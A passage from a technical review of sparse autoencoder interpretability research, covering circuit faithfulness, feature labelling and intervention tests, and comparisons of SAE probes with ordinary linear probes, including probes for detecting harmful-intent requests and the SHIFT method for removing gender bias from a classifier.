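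They then left the errors ablated and restored the highest-scoring features to their original values. They first guessed that the errors mattered because they helped compute one important "plural subject" feature in layer 18, but restoring that feature alone had no effect. Restoring 25 features in layer 18 raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and adding features from layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. With features from layers 16 to 21, as few as three per layer were enough for a full recovery.

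They favour cross-layer superposition as the explanation. On this view, a model can build up a feature over several layers, and an autoencoder trained on one layer may capture only the finished version, leaving the unfinished versions in the error. This fits the circuit, where the errors mattered most in layers 14 to 17, just before the important plural features appeared. Ablating only the errors from layer 18 onwards had little effect.

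The recovery is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because features close to the output will tend to produce the correct verb once they have the correct values, whatever information the errors had carried. The researchers considered that the errors might contain complete features that the autoencoders missed, or older, redundant versions of features that the dictionary includes. To test their own explanation, they tried to train a crosscoder, a dictionary that describes several layers at once, but many of its features never fired and they could not complete the test. Restoring features also did not compensate for the error in the last layer.

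Under all of these explanations, someone reading the feature circuit can identify the plural features in layers 18 to 21, but part of the computation that produces them runs through nodes that nobody can label.

### High faithfulness does not confirm the connections

The faithfulness test used by Marks and colleagues ablates nodes but leaves every connection between the remaining nodes active, whether or not the graph shows it. Two graphs with the same nodes but different arrows would therefore get the same score.

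In the toy model with the ADDER rule, u = 1, m = 3u, d = ReLU(2u + m) and y = 0.5d, so the output is 2.5. Suppose a graph contains all three features but leaves out the direct connection from u to d. Testing its nodes gives a faithfulness of 1, because there are no features outside the graph to ablate. Testing its connections sets u's direct contribution to d to zero, which gives d = 3 and y = 1.5. Faithfulness is then 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, which reveals the missing connection.

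Ablating connections takes more work in a real model because the same activation may have to take different values for different receiving features, as in path patching.

Ablating connections can give different results from ablating nodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that this choice changed the measured faithfulness of the circuit that completes sentences with a name. A circuit with few nodes can also have far too many connections to read, as the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues did.

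Some later studies do score connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests a circuit by replacing the values carried by connections outside it with values from other inputs. Each of the 75 circuits tested outperformed all 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This is useful evidence that the selected connections matter as a group. But random sets are easy to outperform, since few are likely to contain an unbroken route from input to output, and the comparison can't show whether any particular connection is real.

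A more direct test of a connection is to change the earlier feature and see whether the later one responds as predicted. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features, the graph's predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. This makes the graph a good guide to which features will respond most, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are correct. A good prediction also doesn't confirm each connection between two features, because the influence score adds up all the paths between them.

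*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* examines how much feature strengths change in TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. A small change in the input can push one feature out of this selection and bring another in. In five pairs of public autoencoders on neighbouring layers, removing one feature changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the total squared change in feature strengths.

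Standard attribution graphs miss much of this because they hold the set of selected features fixed. In Pythia-70M, the typical error in the predicted changes was 0.74 of the size of the actual change, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Predicting which features would enter and leave the selection reduced the error to 0.12. Yet this corrected graph was worse than the standard one at predicting how the model's choice of verb would change. The features entering and leaving implied a larger change in the activation than actually occurred.

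A graph can therefore correctly predict how features respond to one another and still get the model's answer wrong, so both predictions need testing. The problem with selection is less serious for ReLU autoencoders, like those Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, because their features switch on gradually. In one pair of ReLU autoencoders, features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change.

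### Whether one circuit describes the whole task

Even a circuit with good scores on average may combine features from prompts that the model handles differently. It may also consist largely of features that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani tested both possibilities, which they call consistency and specificity, on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
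- choosing the recipient's name in a sentence about two people
- answering a multiple-choice question about an object's colour
- answering easy science questions
- answering difficult science questions

In the feature experiments on Gemma-2-2B, they used 1,000 examples per task and took the top 10% of scored features in each example as that example's circuit. The task circuit consisted of the features that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task circuit.

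To measure specificity, they set the features in a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they zeroed the other five tasks' circuits instead. The table gives the difference as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Units in the circuit | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
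| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Circuits of whole components recur reliably because much the same components appear in every task. Feature circuits are specific to their tasks but vary greatly between examples. Their consistency was 41% for addition, 29% for the colour questions and 22% for the names, but 2% to 5% for logic and the science questions. When Li and Subramani required a feature to appear in three-quarters of the examples, no task exceeded 8.4%.

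The features that did recur were often important for accuracy. Removing the addition circuit eliminated the model's accuracy on addition. Removing the circuits for the colour and science questions eliminated 55% to 72% of the accuracy on those tasks, well above the loss from removing random features. But removing another task's circuit still eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, so a substantial part of the loss was not specific to the task's own circuit.

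Ablating the logic and name circuits barely reduced accuracy. The model had little accuracy to lose on logic, where it was close to guessing. It was always correct on names, even after Li and Subramani removed the 256 features in the task circuit. When they instead removed each example's own top 10% of features, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. However, the individual circuits are much larger, with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features each, so some of the additional damage may come from removing more of the model.

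The one clear advantage of features over neurons was that their task circuits were smaller, averaging 226 nodes compared with 2,242. Removing either kind of circuit did about the same damage to the task. Dictionary size does not seem to explain the low consistency. With four times as many features per layer, consistency stayed the same for the name and colour tasks and fell slightly for addition.

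The scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with RelP on circuits of attention heads and MLPs in five models. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

The feature results come from one model and from short answers to fairly simple questions. Li and Subramani kept the SAE errors at their original values, so some of the information they meant to remove may have survived in those errors. On their prompts, the errors contained between 6% and 53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. Their circuits are sets of nodes, so the experiments measure how often features recur but not whether the connections between them do.

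## Labelling the graph and testing its predictions

A researcher can measure a circuit's faithfulness or consistency without knowing what any of its features mean. To turn the circuit into an explanation, they have to label its features, describe how each one affects the next, and predict what should happen when one changes.

### Labels and groups

Ameisen and colleagues label features by hand. For each feature, they look at passages where it fires, from strongest to weakest, and at the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. They sometimes start from a label written by a language model, but they found human labels more reliable.

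Features near the network's input and output are the easiest to label. Many early features fire on one word or a few closely related words, and many late features promote a particular next word, so they are labelled "say X". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and researchers may also use their connections to label them. A label chosen this way is weaker evidence. If a researcher calls a feature "Texas" partly because it receives input from "Dallas", that connection can't also confirm the label.

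It is easy to mislabel a feature from text examples alone. Researchers can check labels more completely for arithmetic than for most other behaviours, because they can run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature fires. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because the text that followed it misled them. The feature was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The sum 37 + 58 distinguishes the two labels, since only a "sum ends in 5" feature should fire on it.

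Several features in a graph often have the same role. An 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its active features respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features strengthen the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one unit, called a supernode. They want the features in a group to strengthen one another and to push later features in the same direction. They group features by hand because automatic clustering did not produce groups that suited every claim they wanted to make.

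Grouping also hides the fact that the dictionary's features don't match the concepts in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. A "say during" group therefore contains narrower features, and these change from prompt to prompt. This makes it hard to tell whether an account of one prompt also holds for another. Some features also fit their group only loosely. In a graph about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

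After naming the groups, the researcher writes the explanation as a chain and makes a prediction from each link. For the acronym, "Digital" should strengthen a group that promotes words starting with D, and that group and its counterpart for A should both strengthen "say DA". Suppressing the features for each word did weaken the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA". Predicting which groups should not change is also useful.

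### Agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues labelled circuits for prompts such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where the next word should be "have" even though the nearest noun, "teacher", is singular. These circuits, mentioned earlier, have 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, with a faithfulness of 0.21 in both models.

They describe two pathways, both starting with features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. In one, these features promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help carry information about the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has a group of features that track the number of a noun phrase. These stay active until the phrase ends and promote the matching verb form, most strongly on the phrase's last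 token.

The summary diagrams group the 86 nodes in Pythia-70M under four labels and the 223 in Gemma-2-2B under five. The connections between the groups come from gradient scores. The ablation tests support only the choice of nodes, not the division into two pathways.

The division makes predictions that interventions could check. Replacing the number features on "girls" with those from "girl" should affect both pathways, while suppressing the boundary features at the end of the clause should affect only the second. The suppression should leave the plural features on "girls" at full strength, weaken the plural information at "sees", and shrink the preference for "have" without eliminating it. If the preference disappeared, the first pathway would not be enough to produce any preference by itself.

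Comparing sentence types gives the labels some support. The circuit overlaps considerably with the one for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", and less with the one for simple agreement. This is expected if the boundary label is correct, because a sentence like "The parents are" has no phrase between subject and verb. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, however, so it is unclear whether most of the performance runs through weaker features on the same two pathways or through something else.

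### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested a labelled graph link by link. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph for this prompt suggested that the model does both. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two branches meet at "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention. They then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original strength.

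Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. With "say a capital" suppressed, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

The drop in the "Texas" features when "Dallas" was suppressed is the more direct evidence that "Dallas" connects to "Texas". The changed answers alone would not have confirmed this, because suppressing "Dallas" could have removed "Austin" by cutting the shortcut, without involving the "Texas" features. The "say a capital" features stayed stable, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

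But this argument works only for later features that are free to respond in their own way. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure called constrained patching, which Lindsey and colleagues also follow:

1. Choose a range of layers that ends at an intervention layer.
2. Calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the chosen features had their new strengths.
3. Fix the MLP outputs at those values, so that the intervention has no knock-on effects inside the range.
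4. Let the rest of the model run, with attention patterns held at their original values.

Suppose "Dallas" is in layer 3, "Texas" in layer 8 and "say Austin" in layer 15, and the intervention layer is 8. The change in the input to "Texas" follows arithmetically from the features' directions and the frozen attention, so it will match the direct connection in the graph regardless of what the model normally does. Only the responses of "say Austin" and the answer can show that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects come almost "for free", and that the experiment is informative about what happens further along the chain.

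For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important validation. An output is also easier to interpret than a feature. A feature beyond the intervention layer can show which route an effect took, and the output shows whether the effect matters to the model's behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether they could replace the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because damage to the model might remove "Austin" but is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers chose. The result shows that later layers can combine a state with a request for its capital, but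 not how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut.

Swapping in features for places other than US states sometimes required larger changes in feature strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

### How closely predictions match effects

The Dallas tests establish the direction of a few effects on one prompt. For a broader measure, Ameisen and colleagues compared a graph's predictions with the actual effects of removing features, and found an average rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts.

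The comparison ignored signs, so it would not reveal cases where the graph shows a connection strengthening a feature that it actually weakens. Each removal also covered three layers, starting with the removed feature's own. For later features in those layers, the method guaranteed part of the agreement.

The tests in the case studies are coarser than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features and check whether later groups change in the predicted direction. They also try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes the effect look stronger than it would with a range fixed in advance. They don't measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that the prompt is a maths problem.

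### A failed replication in GPT-2 small

Some attempts to interpret a feature circuit fail at the first feature examined. In a post on the LessWrong forum, David describes a project that applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small to try to fully explain individual predictions. For each of five prompts, he took the feature with the largest estimated effect on the prediction and looked at which tokens it promoted. He reasoned that if the last feature before the output did not make sense, nothing earlier in the graph could explain the answer.

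| Prompt | Model's first choice | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

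David counts two matches, the closing parenthesis and "question" in a line from *Hamlet*. Even for these, the strongest connections from earlier features were uninformative. In each case, two came from features with no clear meaning and one from a feature for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were the same for both prompts. Features that contribute equally to both predictions do not explain why the model predicted either one.

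He thinks the problem is that an ordinary SAE describes the model at only one point in the network, and that such descriptions cannot be combined into a full explanation. He expects that researchers need dictionaries that span layers, and points to Anthropic's use of a cross-layer transcoder to explain how a model does addition.

The five prompts show that the method can fail on ordinary text, but they are too few to estimate how often. Even if they were a random sample, two successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%. The criterion is also strict, because each prediction is tested on a single feature when many may contribute. Lindsey and colleagues, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They used a different standard of success, but failure on several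 prompts would not be surprising with their method either.

The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker still, since David did not try a cross-layer transcoder on the same prompts. His scoring also differed from that of Marks and colleagues in ways that could matter. He analysed single prompts without a contrasting one and estimated each feature's effect from a single gradient, while they averaged over many pairs of prompts and used integrated gradients. The joint replication on GPT-2 by Anthropic and other groups found that per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse than cross-layer ones. If transcoders do give more readable graphs than SAEs, it may be because they replace the MLP rather than because they span layers.

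### Whether removing a feature matters

Chains like the one for Dallas are based on the assumption that the model needs the features in them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this assumption on features that are unusually easy to label, because each corresponds to a single word and its variants. They removed a feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and recorded the change in its word's logit. For comparison, they removed random features from the same dictionary whose average strength was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

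The main tests covered 208 layers in seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of them, removing the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the random ones did. The effects were often small, as these averages across all the models show:

| Type of word | Average change in logit | Features that changed it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 58% |
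| Function words | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 13% |

A fall of 0.063 lowers a word's probability relative to other words by about 6%, and a fall of 0.522 lowers it by about 41%. The word "necessary" therefore overstates the result for most nouns.

Some of the effect arises because Cho and colleagues chose features whose output directions lie close to the model's vector for a word. Gemma models use the same vectors to read words in and to score them as possible next tokens, so removing such a direction tends to lower the word's score automatically. To check for this, Cho and colleagues also compared the features with others equally close to a word vector. The difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

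The effect also depends on depth. In Gemma-2-2B, with Google's public dictionaries, removing a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Removing early features caused more disruption in later layers, partly because more layers followed. An experimenter who measures only the logit may therefore dismiss an early feature that has a clear effect on later features.

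Cho and colleagues then looked for redundancy. They converted the residual stream directly into token scores at the layer where they had removed the feature, and counted the features for which the word kept roughly its original rank (the rank number no more than doubled). This happened for 96% to 98% of features with the dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model, and for 62% to 71% with Google's dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. Where the rank hardly changed, the rest of the residual stream still carried most of the information about the word.

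They attribute the difference mainly to how the dictionaries were trained. But none of the seven main combinations applied the Llama type of dictionary to a Gemma model, so differences between the models may also contribute. A comparison within one model, Gemma-3-1B, is more convincing. One set of dictionaries gave a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers and another in 18 of 25. Whether a feature for a given word seems to matter can therefore depend on which dictionary the researcher uses.

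### Whether effects add up

An account also has to predict what happens when several features change together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 strongest features at one layer and token of a prompt, kept some, removed the others, and measured the model's behaviour. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible combinations for each prompt, used 256 to fit a simple model of the behaviour, and tested it on the other 128.

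The simplest model gives each feature a fixed effect:

a(S) = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ

where S is the set of features kept, the sum covers the features in S, and θ₀ is the response when all 16 are removed. A second version adds a term θᵢⱼ for each pair of features kept together. If two features reinforce each other, their term is positive.

Ma and colleagues measure the fraction of the variation in behaviour that the best additive model leaves unexplained. For an AND gate with two inputs, where the output is 0.5 if both are present and 0 otherwise, that fraction is one third. The measured values were often much lower, with a median of about 0.02 for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B.

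Across three models and six behaviours, the additive model ranked new combinations with an average correlation of 0.978. Adding pairs raised this to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 settings. As a control, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 other directions with the same span and total. The original features left less variation unexplained in every setting, including the Mistral example, where the mixed directions left about 0.12 unexplained. The features therefore describe the response more simply than arbitrary directions do.

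Effects added up much less well when Ma and colleagues steered a model by adding feature directions to push it towards some behaviour. With 16 published steering features in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the additive model ranked combinations with a correlation of only 0.587. Adding terms for pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.779. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%.

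Ma and colleagues tested whether the features' effects add, not whether labels predict those effects. They fitted the effects to the measured responses without using the features' meanings. In the main experiments, they fitted a new model for every prompt, so a good fit on one prompt does not show that a feature has the same effect on another. The results give some support to treating features at the same layer and token as a group with a combined effect. They do not test connections between groups in different layers, because all 16 features were at one layer and token.

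### Signs of a bad explanation

Once the results are known, a researcher can easily find an explanation that fits them. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "36+59=" with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the first result. If they had tried only that intervention, the explanation would have looked like a successful prediction. Labels and groups chosen after an intervention have the same weakness, because a researcher can adjust them until they fit the result.

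An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is another warning sign. In the acronym example, setting the "say A" group to the opposite of its normal strength had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to minus five times its normal strength had a noticeable one. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such interventions need extreme strengths because they capture only part of the real mechanism. That is plausible here, because the group contained only one feature. But a large enough push along a direction that normally plays little role could also change the answer. Testing several strengths, including simple removal, helps separate the two explanations. Smaller changes also tend to be more predictable. When Ma and colleagues halved the contributions they removed, the additive model ranked combinations better in eight of nine settings.

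If removing a feature has no effect, a researcher can always suggest that a backup pathway took over. This may be true, but the account can't be refuted unless someone identifies the backup. If the backup is real, removing either route alone should leave the behaviour mostly intact, and removing both should destroy it. Two routes can also be separate without backing each other up. When the research model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one route starts from his name and the other from "sport". Suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other route, so neither fully compensated for the loss of the other.

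An intervention without a control may show only that damaging the model changes its answer. The obvious control is to change random features of similar strength from the same dictionary, as Cho and colleagues did. Another is to move the intervention to a different token. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at each token in turn. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its rhymes, or the dictionary may lack features for some planned words.

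## What the extra work adds to a probe

People use probes to detect a property or to explain a model's behaviour. Detecting a property, such as harmful intent in a user's message, requires a classifier that is right about new messages, and how it reaches its decisions matters little. Explaining behaviour requires knowing whether the model uses the property, and through which steps. Researchers have compared SAE features with simpler methods for both purposes, and the features do better at explanation than at detection.

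### Detecting a property

An SAE probe is a probe trained on feature strengths instead of the activation itself. Its score is

Σᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(x) + c

where the sum covers a small set of chosen features, θᵢ is the weight of feature i and c is a constant. This probe has less information than an ordinary one, because it ignores the SAE error and all the features outside the set. It could still do better on new data. If the chosen features match the right concepts, the probe has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

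Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They took activations, mainly from Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of each prompt and selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Their baselines were five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

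For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They then compared the two choices on separate test data, so the test results could not influence which SAE probe was chosen. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

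With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions that should favour a small set of meaningful features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, SAE probes generalised worse overall than logistic regression.

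In one of those eight tasks, the probe had to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", and a single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The feature fires on the English phrase but not the French one, so a label such as "mentions of living rooms" is accurate only for English text.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's maximum strength over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to maximum strengths on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But the baseline still saw only one token. They therefore added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to read:

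score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the learned vector q determines each token's weight aₜ, and v serves as the usual probe direction. When this probe was included among the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats this as direct evidence that the choice of baseline matters. It also warns that pooling over tokens does not explain every disagreement between studies, because they also differ in their features and classifiers.

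### DeepMind's negative results and a reply

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a practical problem. In a post on the LessWrong forum, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe training probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to stop the model from refusing. Other prompts looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as a count of the words in a harmful sentence. The test set used different sources and jailbreaks from the training set.

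An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes on five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The features did help in one way, by showing the team that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, which helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, where the ChatGPT texts ended with a full stop more often. They found it through an SAE feature for punctuation, but an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens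 of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation.

This, together with negative results from other groups, led the DeepMind team to give SAE research a lower priority. Samuel Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed with part of the reasoning, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

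A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent is a useful task and a good dictionary should at least have come close. This is persuasive for anyone choosing a detector. The result is harder to interpret as evidence about explanation, because "harmful intent" may be a category that people use and the model does not. A linear probe can build such a category from many weak signals, but nothing in SAE training favors learning a feature for it.

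*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests the dictionaries more directly, using synthetic activations built from known features, so researchers know exactly when each feature is present. Linear probes recognised the features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The probes had the advantage of labels, but the gap suggests that some of the weakness lies in the dictionaries themselves, and Marks's argument does not cover that part.

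A probe can also decode a property easily when no single SAE feature represents it. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, but no individual SAE feature passed the tests for that property.

### Where SAE probes did better

SAE probes did better in an OpenAI study, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). Tillman and Mossing looked for positive sentiment in film reviews, wrong answers to factual questions, and harassment and violence in 2,610 passages. They used a version of GPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 features. Their SAE probes took each feature's maximum over the text and used the 1,000 features that best separated the classes.

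These probes generally outperformed an ordinary probe on the last token, except on sentiment with little training data, where the last token seems to hold most of the signal and the other tokens add noise. When the test data differed in kind from the training data, SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary probes in two of four comparisons. Much like the "living room" feature, they did especially poorly when trained on English passages and tested on other languages.

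A simpler change worked at least as well when labelled examples were scarce. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and applied an ordinary probe to the model's activation after the question. This needed fewer examples and generalised better, but the model must process extra text for every passage. Combining the question with the SAE gave no substantial further gain. They recommend SAE probes where a dictionary is practical but extra processing during monitoring is not. They did not test ordinary probes that learn which tokens to use, so it is unclear how much of the SAE probes' advantage came from the dictionary and how much from using the whole text.

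Extra negative examples can help too when positive ones are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, on one to ten positive examples. For the five best probes, adding many negative examples instead of balancing the classes raised the average AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. With 50 or more positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so rare and subtle misbehaviour may need more data.

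### Removing a bias that the labels don't reveal

The best-known practical use of a feature circuit starts with a badly trained probe. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using the model's activations on short professional biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier that detected only gender would therefore get every training example right, and the labels would not reveal the mistake.

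They call their remedy SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Find the features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's accuracy. This gave 67 features for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B.
2. Read the texts on which each feature fires and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to a person's profession. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, many of them because they concerned gender.
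3. Set those features to zero.
4. Retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, using activations from the altered model.

The last step works because gender is no longer easy to predict from the altered activations, so a classifier has to use some other difference between the two groups.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any of the four groups.

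| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT before retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT after retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
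| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Both original classifiers followed gender more closely than profession. Removing the features almost eliminated the dependence on gender, although in Gemma it also made the classifier worse at recognising professions. Retraining restored that ability without bringing the bias back, and the retrained classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data.

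Neurons could not replace the features here. Marks and colleagues found almost none of the neurons interpretable, so they could not judge which ones to remove. They then used the balanced labels, which SHIFT did not have, to choose 43 Gemma neurons automatically. With those removed, profession accuracy was 65.1% and worst-group accuracy was 5.6%, because the neurons that carried gender also helped to recognise professions.

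Concept bottleneck probing is a much stronger baseline. It measures how closely the model's representation of a text matches each concept in a list, then trains a probe on those measurements alone. SHIFT with retraining improved profession accuracy by 27.3 percentage points in Gemma and 31.2 in Pythia, while concept bottleneck probing improved it by 22.5 and 21.4. Concept bottleneck probing needs no feature circuit, so the circuit can account for at most the remaining 4.8 points in Gemma and 9.8 in Pythia.

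The random control is less demanding, because most randomly chosen features will be inactive on these texts. A harder control would remove randomly chosen active features. Another would remove the whole circuit without reading any labels, to test how much the human judgement contributed. Only three of the 46 features in the Gemma circuit were kept after the inspection, so removing them all might have worked almost as well before retraining.

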